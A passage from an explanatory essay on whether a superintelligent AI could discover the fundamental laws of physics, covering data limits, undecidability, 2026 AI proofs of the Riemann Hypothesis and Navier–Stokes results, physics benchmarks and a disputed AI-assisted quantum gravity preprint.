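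A superintelligence might have found the electron pairs within days, but not by calculating everything exactly. An exact description of *n* interacting electron spins can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 spins that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a speck of metal contains far more than 300 electrons. Quantum computers could avoid some of this difficulty, but probably not all of it. Physicists therefore use approximations and different theories for different scales. Kiefer notes that nuclear physics should follow from the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks together, but the calculations are so complicated that nuclear physicists still rely on simpler models.

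Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, has argued that for some systems, the quickest way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. One of his examples is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own current colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits on one line, but nobody has found a way to predict the middle cell's colour after a million steps that is much faster than working through them, and nobody has proved that no such way exists.

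Physicists often don't need to compute every step. They can predict the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules. Turbulence is harder. The equations for flowing water date from the first half of the nineteenth century. Engineers can use them to estimate the average drag on a ship, but not to predict where each eddy will be in ten minutes. Irreducibility would stop a superintelligence from predicting everything, but it would still allow many useful laws about averages.

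### Three frames of a falling apple

Finding the fundamental laws might take surprisingly little data. The best-known argument for this is *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI. It is set on an Earth where geniuses are common. The stars start to flicker in a code, which turns out to be a picture of about 4 million bits, and the next picture arrives ten years later. From a handful of pictures, people work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. They eventually realise that they are living in a simulation run by the senders, and they outwit the senders.

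The moral of Yudkowsky's story is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it would perhaps rank Newton's theory higher. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* attributes a much weaker claim to the story, that one or two frames would be enough to infer that falling things accelerate at a constant rate.

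The claim relies on a limit from information theory. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Three uncompressed frames from a basic webcam contain about 22 million bits, far more than the few thousand that might be enough to write down the equations of general relativity. But Yudkowsky also mentions a second limit, that a bit provides no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. The claim therefore depends on whether anything in the frames would differ between one theory of gravity and another.

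In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argued that nothing visible in webcam footage of a falling apple would point to Newton's theory of gravity or to general relativity. At 30 frames per second, an apple dropped from rest has fallen about half a centimetre by the second frame and just over two centimetres by the third. A webcam could detect that, and a superintelligence could infer a constant acceleration from it. But in Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre. Over a one-metre fall, its strength changes by about 3 parts in 10 million, far too little for a webcam to detect. The corrections from general relativity are smaller still, less than one part in a billion.

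The webcam couldn't show that masses attract each other, either. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, several billion times weaker than a gentle breeze. In ten seconds each would move about a billionth of a metre. (titotal gives a figure roughly ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) As titotal points out, measuring this kind of attraction takes a deliberate experiment. Henry Cavendish did it in 1798 with heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out the wind.

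Many other theories fit the same frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation needs a planet out of view that is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, so a reasoner who prefers simple explanations might well rank it below the others. titotal reveals at the end that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

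This objection has some good answers. titotal takes the claim to be that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely, whereas Yudkowsky wrote only that it would consider the theory. To a mind at ease with curved geometry, general relativity might seem no more complicated than Newton's theory. The spaceship also helps Yudkowsky's case, because Einstein arrived at general relativity by noticing that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. The shadows and reflections on the apple contain information about light, where Einstein's work on relativity began. But a webcam measures only three broad bands of colour, so most of the detail in the light is lost.

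Yudkowsky is probably right that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, but titotal is right that it couldn't learn from the webcam footage whether the theory was true. As titotal concedes, a real AGI would have far more data. It would start with everything physicists have published.

### Many theories, the same data

Even all the evidence a superintelligence could gather may not single out one theory. A theory is underdetermined when the available evidence fits its rivals equally well. New data can sometimes settle the matter, but not when the rivals predict the same result for every experiment anyone can do, as several interpretations of quantum mechanics do.

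The right data would help with quantum gravity, but they are extraordinarily hard to get. In a November 2026 article on Science 2.0, a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models writes that people already have sophisticated candidate theories, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI system could add another candidate, maybe a better one, but it would need the same evidence.

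The effects of quantum gravity should become strong near the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV (a GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is roughly the energy in the mass of one proton). The most powerful accelerator in the world, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), reaches 13,600 GeV, which is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The LHC's ring is 27 kilometres around, and a ring that reached the Planck energy with the same magnets would be about 2,500 light years around. The physicist on Science 2.0 refuses to call a theory testable if it needs an accelerator as big around as the Earth's orbit, and even that would fall short by a factor of 26 million. An AGI might design something better. Experimental plasma accelerators have reached up to about 100 GeV per metre over short distances, but a machine that reached the Planck energy at that rate would still be 13 light years long.

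String theory shows how large the choice can be. It replaces particles with tiny vibrating strings and needs extra dimensions, which theorists suppose are curled up too small to see. Each way of curling them up gives a universe with different particles and constants, and a common estimate is that there are 10⁵⁰⁰ ways. Picking out one takes about 1,660 bits. Physicists have measured the constants of the Standard Model to very roughly 100 digits in total, or 330 bits. If the universes were spread evenly over the possible values, about 10⁴⁰⁰ of them would fit every measurement. They may not be spread evenly, and Kiefer notes that nobody has yet recovered the Standard Model from string theory. Even a superintelligence might also be unable to carry out the search. In 2006 the physicists Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas showed that in simplified models, finding a universe with the right energy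 for empty space belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

But thinking alone could achieve a great deal if some theory had no adjustable numbers. The fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is a pure number that experimenters have measured to about ten digits. A theory that produced all ten would convince most physicists without any new experiment. The astronomer Arthur Eddington tried to derive the constant around 1930. He argued from first principles that its inverse was exactly 136, then switched to 137 when the measurements improved, but the actual value is about 137.036.

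Eddington's mistake is easier to repeat with AI. The physicist on Science 2.0 would want to know whether the right answer was in the model's training data and how many candidate theories the developers tried before they published one that matched. Luck is unlikely to produce a ten-digit match. If an AI system tried a million unrelated formulas, the chance that any would match all ten digits by accident would be about 1 in 10,000. But a ten-digit match doesn't rule out that the answer was in the training data.

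### Evidence without a larger collider

Physicists can also learn about high energies indirectly. The figures below are rough, and each of the last three applies only to theories that predict the relevant effect.

| Method | Energy it can probe, GeV | Share of the Planck energy |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions at the LHC | 10⁴ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Strongest cosmic rays hitting the air | 10⁶ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Searches for decaying protons | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻³ |
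| Gravitational waves from the early universe, if anyone detects them | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| Timing of gamma rays from distant explosions | 10¹⁹ or more | 1 or more |

Some theories that merge all the forces except gravity predict that protons very occasionally decay. Super-Kamiokande, a detector in Japan, has monitored 50,000 tonnes of water for decades without detecting a decay. Protons must therefore last more than 10³⁴ years on average, which rules out the simplest theory of this kind. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope tested an effect at the Planck energy itself. Some theories of quantum gravity imply that very energetic light travels slightly slower than other light. This would have delayed the most energetic ray from one explosion by about a second over its seven-billion-year journey to the telescope. The ray arrived less than a second after the first light from the explosion, so any such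 effect must be weaker than the simplest versions of these theories implied.

Physicists use precision tests to look for the slight influence of unknown particles on familiar ones. For two decades the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, seemed to disagree with the Standard Model's prediction, and many physicists hoped that new particles were the reason. In 2025 an international group of theorists adopted new supercomputer calculations, and most of the disagreement disappeared. Much of the problem had been in the prediction, which more thinking can help improve.

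Mathematical consistency is another source of evidence. Before the LHC opened, theorists knew that without the Higgs boson or something similar, the Standard Model would give probabilities above 100% for some collisions at around 1,000 GeV. Something new had to turn up below that energy, and in 2012 experimenters found the Higgs at 125 GeV. The argument narrowed the range of energies to search, but physicists still needed the LHC to find out what was there. With the Higgs included, the Standard Model has no similar contradiction within reach of any collider that people could build.

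In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) suggests three quick checks for a theory of quantum gravity and applies them to a preprint that credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The theory should give the right entropy for black holes by counting their microscopic states, have the same symmetry as general relativity, and reduce to general relativity under ordinary conditions. He adds that physics has nothing like Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. An AI system could run his checks on thousands of candidate theories, but several different ones might pass all three.

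A superintelligence could also make discoveries in existing data. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein explained the extra 43 arcseconds per century in 1915. A better thinker might have done it decades earlier. In 2007 astronomers discovered the first fast radio burst, a powerful flash of radio waves from another galaxy, in recordings from 2001. The physicist on Science 2.0 would like AI systems to work from raw data as well as published summaries, and notes that machine learning already does some of this.

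Some information can't be recovered, however. Bunches of protons cross inside the LHC up to 40 million times a second, and each of its largest detectors keeps only a few thousand of those events. Cosmologists have already measured the large-scale temperature pattern of the oldest light in the universe about as well as anyone can, because there is only one sky to observe. The archives may well contain overlooked particles or weak effects, but they include no collisions at the Planck energy, so a superintelligence could get the final theory from them only if that theory had visible effects at much lower energies or explained the constants.

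### Gödel's theorem and undecidable physics

Some physicists argue that logic rules out a complete theory. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer could list them, some statements about numbers can't be proved or disproved from those axioms. He constructed a statement that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this statement". If the axioms proved it, they would contradict themselves. So if they are consistent, the statement is true but has no proof from them.

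Hawking once hoped for a complete theory by the end of the twentieth century, but he gave up that hope in his 2002 lecture. He reasoned that physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe, so a theory of the universe refers to itself, much as Gödel's statement does. Storing information also takes energy, and too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole, so nobody inside the universe can store unlimited information.

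He called the situation "reminiscent" of Gödel's theorem, but an analogy proves nothing. The limit on information is real but enormous. A sphere with a radius of one metre could hold up to about 10⁷⁰ bits, and the equations of the Standard Model fit on a T-shirt. The limit would stop someone from storing a perfect prediction of the whole universe, but not from writing down its laws.

A material's spectral gap is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest, and it affects how the material behaves near absolute zero. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no algorithm can always determine correctly whether a material has a gap from a description of it as a grid of particles that interact with their neighbours.

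The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no general method can tell whether a computer program will ever stop. Cubitt and colleagues designed imaginary materials whose lowest-energy state contains a record of a program running. A pattern of tiles that never repeats divides the grid into squares of ever larger sizes, and each square holds a copy of the program with limited room to run. If the program stops, every square big enough for it to finish adds a little energy, and together they open a gap. If the program runs forever, there is no gap. A method that could always tell whether a material has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

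As a result, a sample of such a material can look gapless at every size tested and then suddenly develop a gap at a larger size that no general method can compute. But the theorem applies only to infinitely large grids. Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial", and they couldn't show that any famous open problem is undecidable. Kiefer therefore goes too far when he writes that the confinement of quarks, the fact that they never appear alone, seems to be undecidable.

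The result may also be fragile. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and two other researchers later extended it from grids to chains of particles. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, showed that an arbitrarily small change to those chains makes the question decidable. In the original chains, markers separate segments that each hold a copy of the program, and the energy advantage of a marker shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer. If each marker has even slightly more energy, the increase outweighs this advantage in long segments, so a computer needs to check only chains up to a fixed length. The proof doesn't cover the two-dimensional grids in the 2015 result.

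All of this concerns the consequences of physical laws. The proof assumes that the laws of each material are known exactly, and shows that no general method can answer certain questions about their effects.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that no purely computational theory of everything is possible. They treat a theory of quantum gravity as a finite list of axioms, then apply Gödel's theorem and two related results. They also conclude that some truths are accessible only through "non-algorithmic understanding" and that the universe can't be a computer simulation.

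If a theory of quantum gravity includes arithmetic, it will leave some statements undecided. But Faizal and colleagues also need those statements to describe physical facts, such as the exact state of a black hole, and they assert this without deriving it. They overstate a related result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin by saying that every sufficiently complex sentence is undecidable. Any theory of arithmetic can prove that a number equals itself, however complex the number. They also rely on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can see truths no machine can prove. If that were right, AI would be the wrong tool for completing physics. But people can be sure that Gödel's statement is true only if they are sure that the axioms are consistent, and they have no infallible way of knowing that either.

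Redden (2025) makes the simplest objection in *Provability vs. Execution*, that a process can follow its rules even if no one can prove everything about it. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. These are the only rules. No general method can determine whether a given pattern will ever settle down, but the grid still moves from one step to the next.

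A scientist who watched the Game of Life could discover its laws too. A cell and its eight neighbours can form only 512 arrangements, so a scientist who assumed that nothing else mattered would only need to see what followed each one. Incompleteness wouldn't prevent this. The scientist still couldn't prove that the assumption was correct, because the rules might change after a trillion steps. Kiefer reaches a similar conclusion about physics on different grounds, arguing that unless space and time come in discrete units, nobody can ever decide whether a given theory is the final one. A superintelligence might therefore find the fundamental laws without ever being certain that it had.

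## What have AI systems achieved in mathematics and physics so far?

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had been trying to solve for decades, and in one case for 167 years. In physics they became very good at calculation, but they haven't discovered a new law of nature. This is partly because a computer can check a proof, whereas a theory of nature also has to agree with experiments.

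### Flowing water and prime numbers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water and air flow. Mathematicians didn't know whether, under these equations, a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on similar breakdowns in fluid equations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author. The researcher denied this. Understanding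 AI reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on 20 November.

These proofs are about the equations, which physicists already knew were an approximation, and they don't mean that real water can reach infinite speed. The equations treat water as continuous, so they stop being accurate at the scale of molecules, before any speed becomes infinite.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, reports in his blog post *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI gave the model simple prompts for 4,000 open problems. He also says that some of the proofs are wrong, and doubts that people can trust the computer checks of others, including the Navier–Stokes proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results in the release. If each result or manuscript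 settled one problem, the success rate was roughly 9 to 18%, before subtracting incorrect proofs.

One of these results brought mathematicians close to the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The inputs for which it gives zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these inputs all have a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann's hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. If so, mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below 10²⁰ with an error of less than 1 part in 100 million. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the real parts all stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1.

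Number theorists have worked through this proof. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the model used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This is encouraging for the optimistic case, because if some problems in theoretical physics also need only a new combination of old ideas, AI could solve them the same way.

### Seventeen million lines

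On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language.

Alpöge chose the approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with finding how many were needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

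A Lean file states a theorem precisely and then lists the steps of the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Nobody has to understand the argument to run this check. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read Alpöge's file, but members of the Lean community had verified it by the next day.

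A proof that passes a proof checker can still be misleading if the theorem in the file isn't the famous problem. Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, already contained a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis only a few lines long. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement.

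The other main danger is a bug in the checker. According to Mint (2026), the community therefore used several checkers, including Lean's own kernel and tools in other programming languages. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the language and its library, then certified "that both the statement and the proof" were correct. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves a more general version.

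The proof is about as strong as evidence for a theorem can be, but mathematicians also want to know why the theorem is true. James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for his work on prime numbers, was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody fully understands it yet. Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, says the prize rules date from before AI, and the institute hasn't decided whether to pay Alpöge.

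Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof, a 900-page draft, without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it a few hours after Alpöge's. Mathematicians are still reading it. If it is correct, at least one person has solved the problem without AI, though his proof will have taken far longer to check than Alpöge's.

### A proof about the wrong universe

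OpenAI has also claimed proofs about Yang–Mills theories, which the Standard Model uses to describe the strong and weak forces. Physicists calculate with these theories every day, but nobody had shown that they make complete mathematical sense in four dimensions. Another Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that they do, and that their lightest particle has a mass above zero, called the mass gap.

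In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Woit quotes OpenAI's announcement that its models had proved the existence of several such theories, including "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". OpenAI finished a Lean version of the basic Yang–Mills proof on 16 October. Woit points out that the announcement didn't mention the mass gap.

A group of physicists checking the work for OpenAI later released its 1,147 pages. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the supposed completion of the Standard Model contains no Higgs field, without which the model can't explain why many particles have mass. He calls OpenAI's description "simply fraudulent" and says the group mostly checked whether the Lean version matched the written claims.

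Woit's point about the Higgs field doesn't depend on any error in the proofs, because flawless mathematics could still describe a universe without the particles we see. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a physicist has to judge whether those definitions match the physical world.

### A formula for gluons

The best-documented AI discovery in theoretical physics is a formula in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026). The paper is about the scattering amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. A scattering amplitude is a number that gives the probability of a particular collision. Each gluon spins in one of two directions, called plus and minus. Physicists had often assumed that if exactly one gluon is minus, the amplitude is zero at the simplest level of calculation, which leaves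 out quantum corrections.

The standard argument for this assumption requires a choice that is impossible when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, so in that case the amplitude doesn't have to be zero. Guevara and colleagues worked out examples with up to six gluons, and the general formula for six already has 32 terms. For one gluon decaying into any number of others, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a simple formula in which the core of the amplitude is always 1, −1 or 0.

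An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula in 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week verifying it by hand and writing the paper, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). They checked the formula against an established method for calculating amplitudes and several rules that any such amplitude must obey. Andrew Strominger, the Harvard physicist who chose the problem, said his team might have found the trick the next day, or "never gotten it".

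Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works for OpenAI, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. The result is new, and other physicists have begun to use it. A follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extends it to gravity, and *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) mentions it as an exception to the usual argument. But the gluons can line up in the required way only in a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time, or if their momenta are complex numbers, so no experiment could observe it. The physicists could be sure of the formula because it follows from laws they already had.

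### Fifty unpublished problems

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested how well AI agents calculate across theoretical physics. They asked experts for the hardest problems they could supply whose answers were new, hard to guess and easy to check. The 50 problems typically take a world expert up to a day each. Many are variations on a published calculation. In one, an agent must adapt a paper on five-dimensional black holes to four dimensions and solve the resulting equations numerically. This took Suvrat Raju, who helped write the paper, about a day.

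Each agent received one prompt per problem and no hints. It could write and run programs, and in one of two rounds it could also search the web.

| Agent | Solved with web search, out of 50 | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra cost less than $3 per problem. Its original score was lower, at nearly 90%. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the physicists showed Astra the human solutions and asked it where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The physicists rechecked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them, and in every such case Astra's answer turned out to be right.

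Each agent had only one try per round, so a score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%, and Astra's lead over Opus could be luck. The physicists were also more likely to notice errors in their own answers when Astra disagreed with them. But the experts confirmed the corrections themselves, and the study's coordinators had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, since one of them works for Google DeepMind.

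The scores barely changed without web access, although many problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature. They call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known methods extend a known result. They suggest that agents haven't yet made a notable breakthrough on their own partly because, in their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a related but easier question when the first proves too hard. They say they can't quantify this.

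*FrontierPhysics* (2026) does measure something similar. It contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. For each task, an agent has to read the literature, plan a project, carry it out and write a paper. None of the 26 configurations tested, which covered 22 models, passed more than 46 of 168 attempts (27%). Reviewers blamed loose reasoning and weak intuition more than gaps in knowledge. One serious flaw fails the whole attempt, so these tasks would be harder than Raju's even for an agent with excellent judgement.

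Working physicists mostly use AI for tasks it does well. Juan Maldacena, one of the best-known living theorists, told Kagan-Kans that he uses it for some calculations and to search the literature. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas, who wrote one of the faulty answers in Raju's test, now uses Astra to check about one of his old papers a day, and it nearly always returns comments. OpenAI gives Karch his subscription for free.

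Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI for a year, used Astra to work outside his own field. Woit describes the result in *AI and Chiral Fermions*. In 1998 Martin Lüscher found a way to put a simplified version of the weak force on a grid of points, which physicists need to define the theory exactly. Craig proposed a strategy for extending this to cases that include the Standard Model, and Astra led the proof. Woit, who is scornful of OpenAI's other releases, considers this one more interesting for fundamental physics and notes that it took much more human work.

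### A quantum theory of gravity, with help from GPT-6 Astra

In September 2025 Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model would count as AGI if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how. Deutsch said he thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

Fourteen months later, on 25 November 2026, a preprint claimed to achieve much of the first half. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum version of general relativity for empty spacetime. Its only author, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, gives his affiliation as Stanford but also works for OpenAI. He says that he developed several of the calculations and proofs with Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

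The equations of general relativity include constraints that the state of any region must always satisfy. Chandrasekaran considers the region between two events, bounded by the paths that light takes out of the first and into the second. He solves the constraints on that boundary in the non-quantum theory, which leaves a set of independent quantities, and then turns these into quantum operators. As a check, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. He gets a finite answer, whereas the usual approximation gives infinity.

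This is the preprint to which Oppenheim applied his three quick checks, and he thinks that it fails all of them.

| Check | Chandrasekaran's claim | Oppenheim's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The right black-hole entropy, from counting microscopic states | The entropy follows from a sum over the states inside | He uses an older argument and doesn't count states. His proof that the number of states is finite assumes what it should show |
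| The same symmetry as general relativity | The theory satisfies a list of axioms that includes the symmetry | He imposes the symmetry and never shows that such a theory exists |
| General relativity under ordinary conditions | Einstein's equations follow as the low-energy limit | The argument needs an operator that he never constructs |

Oppenheim's wording of the second objection is a little unfair, because Chandrasekaran tries to verify the axioms for his theory in an appendix. But that verification relies on the states he constructed earlier and on his proof that a region has finitely many of them, so it can only be as sound as that proof, which Oppenheim disputes under the first check.

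The third objection concerns the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how the system changes over time. Chandrasekaran obtains it by applying a general rule to the corresponding quantity in Einstein's theory. A field has infinitely many variables, so writing down such a rule doesn't guarantee that the operator exists. The rest of his derivation follows a fairly standard pattern, so most of the difficulty is in the step Oppenheim says is missing.

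Oppenheim accepts the non-quantum part of the work. He objects that the constraints can be solved first in several ways, which would almost certainly lead to different quantum theories. He also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach. They found 21 and judged that the preprint solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. This count is weaker evidence than his own arguments because he didn't check every detail. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that Oppenheim also has a rival theory of gravity.

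Woit was blunter, dismissing the paper as worthless and as a publicity stunt by OpenAI, according to a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He said he had looked through thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity, and that none had held up. That record is a good reason to expect this paper to fail too, but it isn't evidence of a specific error. In the same report, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri is more positive about the work involved, which he thinks would have taken years without AI.

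It is undisputed that the preprint covers only spacetime without matter and makes no prediction that anyone can measure yet. Chandrasekaran does recover a correction to black hole entropy that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. A mismatch would have been a serious problem, but matching a published number is much weaker evidence than a successful new prediction.

Chandrasekaran had said in October, before the criticism, that it takes human judgement to tell whether a result is legitimate or relevant, especially when the result is not a proof that software can check. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he leaves the choice of question and the physical assumptions to the scientist. The AI agents help with calculations, try other approaches and review arguments.

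That judgement is likely to become scarcer. At the average price Chandra and colleagues paid for Astra, 400 million tokens would cost about $1,200. If a long, technical theory of quantum gravity costs so little to generate, physicists will probably see many more of them, and each may take experts weeks to assess.

Even a theory without mathematical errors would need a further test by observation, which faster mathematics couldn't replace. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) makes the comparison with general relativity. Einstein's theory explained the known drift in Mercury's orbit, but physicists also wanted it to predict something nobody had measured. It implied that the Sun should bend starlight twice as much as Newton's theory would suggest, and in 1919 Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues measured the effect during an eclipse.

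### Laws or good guesses?

An AI system could also predict measurements well without finding the law behind them. For centuries, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well by modelling their motion as circles upon circles, without discovering the law of gravity.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for this problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force weakens with the square of the distance, but the program found a nonsensical formula, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The network had apparently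 learned many local rules that worked for the orbits in its training data.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on the training. They made the network predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to its inputs to help it cope with small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done in the seventeenth century. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole orbit and instead developed an internal representation of the force. This is an improvement, but knowing which law they wanted the network to find helped Liu and colleagues choose the right restrictions.

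Both studies used small networks, so they don't settle what a system like Astra can do, since it can write its own program to search for formulas. But the only problem Astra missed with web access in Raju's test was of this kind. It had to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the five agents succeeded. One slightly ambiguous problem isn't much evidence, but more problems like it would show whether the agents are generally weak at them.

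### A model from 1911

Hassabis has since made his test for AGI more specific. He would train a model only on text written up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would remove the main difficulty in judging today's systems, which is that their training data includes the answers to nearly every solved problem in physics.

The date makes the test easier than it sounds. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry. Mathematicians already had the tools to describe curved spaces. Einstein had also predicted in 1911 that the Sun bends starlight, though by half the correct amount. The model would still have to work out how these pieces fit together and find the right equations,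 which took Einstein four more years and several failed attempts.

Researchers have started to build models trained only on old texts, mostly for purposes other than Hassabis's test. A team at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of small models for historians, and the version with the earliest cutoff uses texts up to 1913. That is nearly early enough for the test, although Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity that year. Talkie, a larger model from 2026, was trained on texts up to the end of 1930, which could have included descriptions of the theory. As far as is publicly known, no model has passed the test.

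A failure would be hard to interpret because people may not have written enough before 1911 to train a model as capable as Astra. Ranke-4B was trained on about 80 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what large modern models are trained on. A success could be misleading too. Scanned old books often contain modern introductions or carry the wrong date, so the training data could include the answer. The person asking the questions could also hint at the answer, for example by telling the model to think about a falling lift.

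Even if a model clearly passed this test, that would not show it could solve the open problems of physics. Einstein could check his equations against the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had already measured, but a model that tried to combine gravity with quantum mechanics would have no comparable measurement.

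## How have earlier forecasts of this kind turned out?

People were forecasting the end of physics, nearly free energy and towns in space long before anyone expected AI to deliver them. Many of their deadlines have passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that people use to estimate how often a kind of forecast comes true. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned how useful one can be in the 1970s, while writing a school textbook with colleagues. They expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

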